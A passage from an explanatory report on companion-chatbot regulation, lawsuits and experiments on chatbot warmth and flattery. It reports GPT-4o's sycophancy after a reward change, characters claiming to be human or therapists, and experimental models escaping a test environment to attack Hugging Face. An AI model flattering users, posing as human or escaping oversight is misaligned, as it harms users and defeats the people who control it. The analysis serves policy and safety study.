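Read literally, some of the bans prohibit harmless or even useful behaviour. A maths tutor that called itself "your tutor" would be claiming a professional relationship. An assistant that suggests recipes could not use what a 15-year-old told it last week about a peanut allergy. More seriously, an assistant could not use a teenager's mention of suicidal thoughts yesterday to interpret an ambiguous message today. California's restriction on memory has an exception for information needed to keep the child safe, but New York's has none.

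Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, makes a similar criticism in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). Gluck says several categories are broadly worded or undefined, so it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse), Gluck contrasts these categorical bans with California's system of assessments, testing and audits. An advantage of New York's approach is that a regulator can open an app, find a forbidden feature and sue without first evaluating a company's paperwork. But a company cannot defend itself by showing that it took reasonable measures, even when a model flatters a user only occasionally. Bans on opinions and flattery are also open to free-speech objections.

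Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. A court can also order a company to give up its profits, pay damages, and destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The last remedy could be the most expensive, because it could force a company to retrain a model. The attorney general's office also helped draft the law, according to Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). The Assembly passed the bill unanimously despite significant opposition from technology and business groups, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

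| | Article 47 (New York) | SB 243 (California) | SB 1119 (California) | S9051B (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Main duties from 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Chatbots covered | Those that simulate a relationship in three listed ways | Those able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Same as SB 243 | Almost any conversational AI |
| Users protected | Everyone | Everyone, with extra duties to known minors that SB 1119 repeals | Under-18s | Under-18s |
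| Main requirements | AI notices and a self-harm protocol | AI notices, a self-harm protocol and yearly reports | Risk assessments, time limits, conduct rules and audits | No "unsafe" features |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Injured users | Public prosecutors; harmed children or their parents | Attorney general |
| Amount | Up to $15,000 a day | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Up to $15,000 per affected child; actual damages in private suits | Up to $25,000 per violation, plus damages and profits |

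Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026, before New York passed its second, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require disclosure that the user is talking to AI and a protocol for suicidal users, but they cover different products. Most are limited to chatbots with human-like features that sustain a relationship. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation, and only Hawaii has no exception for business or other narrow uses. Every state except New York and Rhode Island gave minors extra protection, and New York has since done so through S9051B. Connecticut's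 law is the closest to the bill Newsom vetoed in 2025. It bars a company from offering minors a companion if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions. A company operating nationally has to reconcile all of these laws, while President Trump has warned the states not to regulate AI at all.

### Australia's online safety code

Australia regulates companion chatbots through a code that industry drafted in 2025 for "designated internet services", a category that also includes pornography sites and file-hosting services such as Dropbox. The eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, approves such codes and enforces them under the Online Safety Act 2021, with penalties of up to A$49.9 million.

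Whether a provider must use age assurance depends on its written risk assessment. Qualified staff must estimate how likely the system is to generate restricted material, such as sexually explicit content, self-harm material or instructions for violence. They must also consider how old the users are and how many are children. If the risk is high, the provider must check users' ages and monitor how well the checks work. If the risk is medium, it can either check ages or take measures that make harmful output less likely.

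A companion chatbot's emotional pull does not itself trigger an age check. An app whose characters produced explicit stories would probably need one, but a platonic companion that kept a 13-year-old talking until midnight every night probably would not, as long as it never produced restricted content. Fraser and colleagues think future guidance from the Commissioner might help correct this, because the code requires providers to consider such guidance in their risk assessments and it could cover dependence.

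The code is stronger on supervision. Providers must take complaints, pass suitable ones to the Commissioner, report every year on compliance and employ trust and safety staff. Sites that distribute models must also report on compliance, and must enforce terms that require their customers to follow Australian law. This could matter most for open-weight models, because a download site is one of the few places where a regulator can intervene after release. In April 2026, Fraser and colleagues described these powers but mentioned no fine or court case against a chatbot provider.

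A lawyer, a psychologist and an information systems researcher compared the texts of the Australian code, the two American laws of 2025 and OpenAI's own safety policies, and sorted the measures into three groups. "Locks and blocks" keep certain users out or prevent certain content. Relational measures address how the chatbot and user interact over time. Accountability measures let outsiders check and enforce the other measures. No regime was strong in all three. Australia was strong on locks and blocks and on accountability but had few relational measures, and the American laws relied mainly on notices, crisis referrals and lawsuits.

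OpenAI's policies went furthest on relationships. They provided for moving a severely distressed user to a less emotive model, notifying parents and possibly contacting emergency services. OpenAI also treated emotional reliance on the chatbot as a sign of trouble in itself. But nobody outside the company could verify or enforce these measures, and OpenAI acknowledged that distress was hard to detect reliably.

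Fraser and colleagues judge the Australian code the most balanced of the three. One of the researchers holds an honorary advisory post with the eSafety Commissioner, which they disclose. The study did not measure harm to users or what chatbots produce, so their judgment covers only how the rules are designed. SB 1119 has since combined age checks, limits on the chatbot's relationship with the user, and outside audits in one law. That combination is close to what the three researchers asked for, but the law covers only children.

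Fraser and colleagues want to go further and impose a general duty of care, which would require providers to prevent foreseeable harm and act in users' best interests. They think specific rules don't address the power a company gains over people who depend emotionally on its product. California considered a narrower duty. Earlier drafts of SB 1119, available in CalMatters' bill tracker (2026), imposed a duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of the listed harms to a minor, and let families seek punitive damages. The final law includes neither provision. Fraser and colleagues had expected companies to resist an open-ended duty because companies want to know what they are liable for. They point to Britain, where similar pressure turned a proposed duty of care for online platforms into a set of specific rules.

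### The dispute over age checks

SB 243's extra protections apply only to users the operator "knows" are minors, which gives operators a reason not to ask about age. A company that never asks will know of few minors and can send the reminders required for minors to very few users. Most of the twelve state laws reduce this incentive by also counting users whom the provider has reason to know are minors, as Tobey and colleagues explain. Colorado requires commercially reasonable efforts to estimate age, and Georgia does so where the risk of sexually explicit content justifies it.

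SB 1119 relies mainly on a signal from the user's device to determine the user's age. Under another California law, AB 1043, a parent enters a child's age or date of birth when setting up a device, and the device tells apps which of four age brackets the user belongs to (New University, *Newsom signs new social media bill promoting protections for children*). The chatbot company receives the bracket but no identity document. The California State Senate calls the signal privacy protective, which is fair, but it is only as accurate as what the parent entered, and a child who inherits a parent's old phone may count as an adult.

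S9051B requires stronger proof of age. An operator may provide the twelve features only if it has no actual knowledge that the user is a minor and has used an approved method to establish that the user is not one. Until detailed regulations are in place, it must use a reasonable method that guards against circumvention. It may take users' word for their age only if they say they are minors. To protect privacy, the operator must offer more than one method, including at least one that requires no government identity document or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. It must delete the information immediately after the check unless another law requires the operator to keep it.

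The Business Council, a New York employers' group, argued that mandatory age checks in an earlier version of the bill contradicted its "actual knowledge" test. The two can be reconciled, since the check is a separate condition and an operator that skips it cannot plead ignorance. However, adults must then undergo an age check to use a companion with a personality. Deletion rules reduce the risk of a leak, but some adults will still hesitate to show identification to a service where they discuss sex or depression.

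Errors add to this burden. Suppose a service has 10 million users, of whom 1 million are minors, and its age estimate is wrong for 5% of each group. It would treat 50,000 minors as adults and 450,000 adults as minors. Almost a third of the users it placed in the child category would be adults, because adults outnumber minors nine to one. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever minors are a small share of users. OpenAI predicts age from how people use ChatGPT and lets adults correct a mistake by verifying their age. This spares most users a document check, but adults it mistakes for minors have to give up more information than other users to correct the error.

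Teenagers may also lose access to useful tools. The New York bill bans features and lets a company offer minors a plainer assistant. The Business Council therefore overstated what the text does when it said the bill would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential technology, including educational and general-purpose tools. But companies may decide that a separate version for New York's teenagers is not worth building, especially in nine weeks. Alibaba and ByteDance closed their character features for everyone when faced with rules they found hard to apply.

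Opponents of Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s make a similar criticism, saying it harms marginalised young people most and abruptly removes connections they rely on. Fraser and colleagues acknowledge this criticism but consider it weaker for chatbots because children can still use safer versions. They also ask providers to introduce restrictions gradually and with notice.

Companies can avoid some of these age checks by making the product safer for everyone. In California, an operator that gives all users the children's protections does not have to determine anyone's age, though an adult who wants to talk for more than an hour at a time must still satisfy the operator that they are not a child. In New York, an operator that removes the twelve features for all users does not have to check ages. Australia gives medium-risk services a similar choice. This could be the cheapest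 way for a homework assistant to comply, but a companion app would have to give up most of what it sells.

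## Lawsuits over harm from ChatGPT and Character.AI

Courts can regulate what a chatbot does to its users even where no legislature has passed a law about chatbots, by using product liability, negligence and consumer protection law, which all predate AI. Families and state governments in the United States now rely on these laws in dozens of suits against OpenAI and Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI. Most of what follows is still allegation, and the most important ruling so far decided only that a case could proceed.

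### What a plaintiff must show

Plaintiffs mainly use three legal routes, often alongside a claim of ordinary negligence.

Under design defect law, a company is liable for a dangerous product even if it took care in making it. California courts can find a design defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits, taking into account whether a safer design was feasible. Adam Raine's parents make the first argument about ChatGPT, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Under either test, the plaintiff must show that the design caused the injury. The chatbot must also count as a product, which the companies dispute.

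To win a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff must show that the company knew or should have known of a danger that ordinary users would not recognise, and that it gave no adequate warning. The plaintiff must also show that a warning would probably have prevented the harm. A parent can plausibly say that she would have taken the app away, but it is harder to argue that a warning would have stopped an adult who kept using a chatbot despite signs of trouble. The warning about minors that SB 243 requires could make failure-to-warn claims harder to win in California.

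A consumer deception claim concerns what the company told the public. The plaintiff must show a statement or practice likely to mislead reasonable consumers, and a private plaintiff usually must also show a resulting loss. A state attorney general can generally seek penalties and a court order without proving that the statement injured any particular person, which is probably why states rely so heavily on these claims.

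Causation is hardest to prove when the user was already distressed. Plaintiffs generally have to prove only that the chatbot was a substantial factor in the harm, and a company that injures an unusually vulnerable person is still liable. But courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation unless the defendant could have foreseen it. Chat transcripts help plaintiffs here because they record what the user disclosed and how the system replied, though they cannot show what would have happened if it had replied differently. In a suit described in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT worsened delusions he already had. A jury would have to separate the chatbot's contribution from that of the illness. Studies of users in general could show that such harm is possible,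 but not that ChatGPT harmed him in this way.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a ruling by the federal court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out her allegations. Sewell began using Character.AI in April 2023 and talked mainly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of them. He quit his basketball team and spent more time alone. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder. At this early stage the judge had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true, so the ruling did not decide what caused Sewell's death.

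On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to go ahead. She treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included the lack of age checks and of ways to report problems. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* points out that much of Garcia's complaint concerned the conversations themselves, including sexual exchanges and remarks about suicide. Conway reasoned that these conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects" (Law360, *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). That reasoning is generous to plaintiffs, because almost any harmful conversation with a child would be impossible if the app kept children out.

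The failure-to-warn and deception claims also survived. For failure to warn, it was enough that Garcia said she would have stopped Sewell from using the app if she had known the danger. The deception claim concerned characters that insisted they were real people and others labelled as psychologists or therapists. Conway dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress because the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough.

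Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app, but Conway let Garcia argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component, because the app's model allegedly originated at Google and depended on Google's computing services. Garcia could also argue that Google had knowingly assisted, since its own researchers had warned that users might read too much into a chatbot's words. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman worries that the ruling seems to make any company that supplies a model for someone else's app strictly liable for the resulting harm. Liability would then reach model developers as well as the operators whom the companion laws regulate. But the ruling can be read more narrowly. Conway said that merely using technology similar to what Google had made public would not make Google a component supplier, and stressed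 how closely Google had tailored its services to the startup. A developer that only published an open-weight model would have a good argument that it was not liable.

The parties settled on 7 January 2026, according to an online tracker of AI speech cases, which does not list the terms. So no jury decided whether the app caused Sewell's death, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Other judges may find the ruling persuasive but do not have to follow it.

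### Raine v. OpenAI and the coordinated cases

The parents of Adam Raine, after whom California named SB 1119, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. They claim wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that OpenAI already had technology that blocks requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If true, this would help them show that a safer design was feasible. On the day they sued, OpenAI published a blog post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including easier access to emergency services.

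In its formal answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, which had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. A jury could regard those referrals as evidence that the safeguards worked, or that the system repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation.

On 30 January 2026 a judge ordered that Raine be coordinated with other suits against OpenAI. The total is 13 according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), though most accounts give 12. Under coordination, one judge manages the evidence and legal questions that the cases share, but each plaintiff still has a separate claim. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' breakdown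 of eight of the cases. Five of the eight are wrongful death cases, and those who died were 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. The newest laws in California and New York protect only minors, so they would not have covered the three adults.

About two dozen suits were pending by July 2026, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). These steps have been procedural, and Raine is still pending a year after the family filed it.

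### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of the plaintiffs, says in *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP* that the coordinated cases all arise from GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in May 2024. An episode in April 2025 made the model notorious for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. Users had found that ChatGPT praised almost anything they proposed. OpenAI later said that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and that this raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

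The problem came from how OpenAI had tuned the model. After initial training, developers adjust a model by rewarding the answers they prefer. For this update, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like answers that agree with them, so the new reward weakened the effect of the existing one that had limited flattery. OpenAI's standard tests and a trial with a small group of users gave good results. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update.

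The update did not make GPT-4o more powerful by any measure used in capability rules. OpenAI fixed the problem by restoring the earlier version, without having to make the model less capable.

Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released the update it later withdrew, so the update cannot have contributed to his death. The plaintiffs in seven suits filed in November 2025 alleged more broadly that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). They will need evidence that GPT-4o was also dangerous without the update. The April episode still helps them, because it shows that OpenAI could make the model more or less flattering and could act within days.

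### The states' suits

Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes the complaint as a template that other states could adapt to their own consumer protection and privacy laws. Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June. The suit's ten counts include four for deceptive and unfair practices, two for negligence and two for product liability, and the state also seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable (The Next Web, *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*). Later that month, 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy, methods of keeping users engaged, and the treatment of minors and older people, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*.

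On 14 October 2026 eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They coordinated their suits and share outside lawyers. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main claim is that OpenAI told parents and the public that ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful. The states allege that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide, violence and delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and used flattery and imitation of emotion to build dependence. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

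The states want penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. According to *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026), they also want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can give certain assurances about them. That would be a capability rule imposed by a court under consumer protection law. The demand follows from a part of the suits that has little to do with emotional harm. In July, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. In August, fifteen attorneys general wrote to Altman about the attack (Attorneys General of 15 states, 2026), and six of them later joined the October suits. Idaho now alleges a "plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

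OpenAI replied that it had built protections for teenagers that many rivals lack, and called for policies that apply to the whole industry. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards on suicide and sexual conversations. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents the states describe may predate that version. But Common Sense Media, a children's media watchdog, reported in October that some of the new version's protections did not work as intended. OpenAI also said that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). That average is weak evidence about the users most at risk, because if one teenager in a hundred spent five hours a day with the chatbot, that would add only three minutes to it.

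The states are repeating the strategy they used against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In 2023, 42 attorneys general sued Meta, also accusing it of designing products that hooked children while assuring parents the products were safe. In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). In August, Meta agreed to settle with nearly every state for $18 billion and to strengthen protections for children. The coalition that sued OpenAI in October is much smaller, and seven of its eight attorneys general are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

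Two large states with Democratic attorneys general followed in November. Oregon is seeking $2.035 billion from OpenAI over child safety and emotional dependence, according to *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026). That is nearly 70,000 times the largest fine under China's companion rules, though a court may award far less. California's suit, filed a day earlier, concerns the Hugging Face attack. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, models it knew to be dangerous.

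The federal government has done less. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into how AI chatbots affect children and ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character Technologies, to provide information. The FTC acted under its power to study an industry, which does not in itself lead to penalties. An earlier FTC study of social media companies under the same power took almost four years and produced a staff report.

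### Free speech and design

The First Amendment to the US constitution restricts the government's power to punish speech, including through civil damages. American courts have repeatedly dismissed suits that blamed songs, films and video games for a suicide or a killing. Character Technologies argued in Garcia that a chatbot's words deserve the same protection, and that damages would restrict the public's right to receive them. The company called the suit an attempt at "regulation via tort law", as quoted in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026).

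Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. But she was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants had not explained how it resembled the media that courts already protect. Goldman objects that speech means stringing words together. FIRE, a free-speech organisation that supported the defendants' attempt to appeal, calls the judge's analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. If chatbot output had no protection, a state could forbid a chatbot to criticise its governor, much as China's rules require AI companions to uphold official history.

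Garcia's lawyers answered that a model's output is a computation and expresses nobody's ideas. They also argued that even if the output is speech, leaving out age checks and filters for obscene material is a design choice, and fixing it would not change what the company may express (Law360, *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*). On this view, a court that penalises a bad design regulates conduct, as it would with a car that lacked brakes.

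Goldman calls the line between design and content illusory, because an app's design is part of its developer's expression and nobody can describe the defect without describing what the app said. Goldman also cites a ruling on the game Roblox in which a judge observed that "addictive" may be just another word for engaging. A further objection, that the government may not require age checks online at all, has lost force since June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornographic websites.

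The design argument is strongest where the remedy would leave the chatbot free to discuss any subject, as with age checks, breaks or a connection to a crisis line, and weakest where the only alleged defect is an opinion or a piece of information. Flattery falls in between. It consists of words, but OpenAI increased it in April 2025 by changing a training reward, without choosing or wanting any particular sentence, which looks more like engineering than editing. However, a newspaper's house style is also a general choice about words, and courts would certainly protect it.

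OpenAI is also defending newer suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Relatives and others allege that ChatGPT helped or encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has argued that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October a widow told the court that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

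### Lawsuits as a form of regulation

A major advantage of liability over rules on product effects or model capabilities is that nobody has to predict which feature or model will prove dangerous, because the court examines an injury that has already happened. The same law covers adults and children, companion apps and general-purpose assistants. Plaintiffs can also demand internal documents, which might show what OpenAI knew about GPT-4o's flattery before it released the model. The threat of damages can lead companies to change their products well before a verdict. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025, while Garcia was pending, though it also faced pressure from legislators.

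But litigation is slow. Garcia ended without a trial after more than a year, and Meta's settlement with the states came about three years after most of them sued. OpenAI replaces its models far faster, so a court may rule on a model that is no longer in use. Settlements can also leave the central questions unanswered. A company that settles every strong case can keep its documents out of a public trial and avoid an unfavourable precedent.

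The results are uneven too. Eleven states are suing OpenAI in their own courts, under different statutes, and could receive contradictory orders. Suits over a single event can also proceed separately. After a man killed his mother and himself, both estates sued OpenAI on similar grounds. OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss or pause one suit because of a parallel case in state court, but the judge declined, Courthouse News reports. A court order also binds only the companies in the case, so Meta's rivals remained free to ignore the protections it had accepted. A small companion app, unlike OpenAI, may have neither the money to pay damages nor enough users to attract plaintiffs.

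A statute can remove some of this uncertainty. SB 243 lets an injured user sue over a missing crisis protocol without first persuading a judge that a chatbot is a product. The user must still show that the failure caused the injury, and any compensation for the families in the pending cases will come after a death.

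## What experiments show about chatbots' effects on users

A court decides whether a chatbot injured one person, but lawmakers who write product-effect rules have to judge whether certain features harm users as a group, and whether a notice, a time limit or a design change would reduce that harm. Since 2025, researchers have run several large randomised trials that bear on whether these features cause harm. Some of the most useful evidence on whether such measures reduce it comes from an older rule on video games.

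In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to different versions of a chatbot at random, so the groups should be alike in every other way. If the groups differ afterwards by more than chance would explain, the chatbot is the likely cause. A survey of people who chose how much to use a chatbot cannot support that conclusion.

### The trial by MIT and OpenAI researchers

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Seven of the researchers worked at MIT and four at OpenAI. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, the model at issue in the coordinated lawsuits.

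The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, each combining one of three forms of chat with one of three kinds of topic. The forms were text, a neutral professional voice and an emotionally engaging voice. The topics were anything the participant liked, a set personal question each day (such as what they were most grateful for) or a set impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped modern technology).

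Questionnaires measured four outcomes: loneliness (scored from 1 to 4), socialising with other people (0 to 5), emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5), and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with harmful consequences. The table gives the main regression coefficients, which estimate how the outcomes differed at the end of the study after adjusting for each participant's starting score.

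| | Loneliness | Socialising | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice, compared with text | −0.04 | None reported | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice, compared with text | −0.03 | +0.03 (not significant) | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics, compared with free choice | +0.03 | None reported | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day (not assigned) | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

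The differences between randomly assigned groups were small, and some were unexpected. People who used voice ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, even though a voice seems more human than text. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less dependent.

Even these comparisons are imperfect, because the researchers adjusted for the time each person spent chatting, which the assigned version had influenced. People assigned to text chatted for an average of 4.35 minutes a day, and those assigned to the engaging voice for 6.16. Adjusting for something that the treatment has changed can distort the estimate of the treatment's effect.

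Across all nine groups, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks. These changes are little evidence of ChatGPT's effects, because every participant used it. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could have had the same effect, and a group without a chatbot would have been needed to tell these explanations apart.

The best-known result, in the table's last row, is that people who chatted longer were lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot. Although the trial was randomised, participants chose how long to chat, so this result is only a correlation. Lonely people may have talked more. Adjusting for loneliness at the start helps, but it cannot account for what happened during the month. For example, someone whose partner left in the second week would have become lonelier and also had more time to chat.

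The use that the trial classed as "heavy" was also fairly light. The average was 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the effects on someone like the Chinese student who talked to her Doubao character for more than five hours a day.

A later analysis of the same trial, *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), gives stronger evidence of cause. Participants said at the beginning and end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among people assigned personal topics, preference for a human fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those free to choose their topics, the fall was 5.4% and the rise was 9.5%. The group assigned impersonal topics hardly changed. Because participants were assigned to these groups at random, the personal conversations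 probably caused the shift, though stated preferences may not match what people later did. The personal-topic group also scored lower on emotional dependence than the free-choice group, so regulators could reach opposite conclusions depending on which measure they used.

### Chatbots that seek a relationship

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of a chatbot's warmth by adjusting the internal calculations of an open-weight model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with users. The five settings ranged from cold, where the model was formal and distant, to warm, where it joked, simulated emotion and claimed to have had experiences of its own. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes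 every weekday for four weeks.

The warm versions increased attachment. Users' sadness when the conversations ended was 6 points higher on a 100-point scale than with the cold versions, and their intention to seek AI companionship was also about 6 points higher. But the warm versions became less appealing over time. Users rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth.

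Psychologists distinguish between liking something and wanting it, and people with an addiction can want something without liking it. Kirk and colleagues found that, over the month, 23% of participants became sadder when conversations ended while liking the chatbot less. They estimate that one more person will develop this pattern for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the warm version also discusses emotional topics.

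One extra case in 23 implies that roughly 25% of people with a warm version showed the pattern, against 21% with a cold one, so most of those who showed it with a warm version would probably have shown it with a cold one too. A person could also fit the pattern by becoming slightly sadder and slightly less impressed over four weeks, so fitting it is not a diagnosis.

The trial found no corresponding damage to health. Emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, differed between the warm and cold versions by no more than about a twentieth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely people's scores vary). Loneliness and social connection did not differ detectably either. After a month, people assigned to discuss emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than people assigned to discuss politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A separate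 trial, in which 1,506 people talked to the AI only once, suggests that this gap arose more because discussing politics helped than because discussing emotions did harm. People who discussed politics for a month ended up better off than those who had a single conversation, while people who discussed emotions ended up about the same. This comparison is weaker because people were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other.

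### Chatbots that flatter

Flattery changes what people think of their own conduct. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how common it is. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster at fault in every case they chose. On average, 11 AI models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

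In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering AI. Those with the flattering AI rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in a less realistic experiment, in which 804 other people read an AI's verdict on an invented dispute. Both experiments come from an earlier version of a study that Cheng and colleagues (2026) published in *Science*. The published version covers three experiments and 2,405 people, and has the same main result.

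These effects followed a single conversation, and the researchers measured whether people intended to apologize, not whether they did. The comparison AI in the invented disputes also sided with the forum, so part of the gap may come from criticism lowering people's opinion of themselves.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to none. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Compared with the neutral AI, the flattering one reduced people's satisfaction with their real social lives from 5.70 to 5.51 on a 7-point scale. It also narrowed by 0.37 points the gap between how inclined they were to ask friends and family for advice and how inclined they were to ask the AI. It did not change how much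 time they spent with other people.

Both effects are about 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call small. If we compared a random person from each group, the one with the flattering AI would report lower satisfaction about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The satisfaction measure was exploratory, so that finding needs confirmation.

Competition is unlikely to remove flattery, because users like it. When 500 people tried Ibrahim and colleagues' three AIs without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, mainly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study rated flattering answers higher in quality and trusted them more. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings in April 2025 had rewarded this preference.

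### Evidence of benefit and of longer use

People often feel better after talking to a chatbot, at least briefly. Kirk and colleagues' warm versions improved mood more than the cold ones, though the advantage shrank over the month. Some studies also report less loneliness. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of 291 older people living alone, in which frequent use of an AI smart speaker correlated with less loneliness two months later. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combined three randomised trials and found an average effect that favoured the AI, but the trials had only 190 people in total, so the result was compatible with either a large benefit or a large harm.

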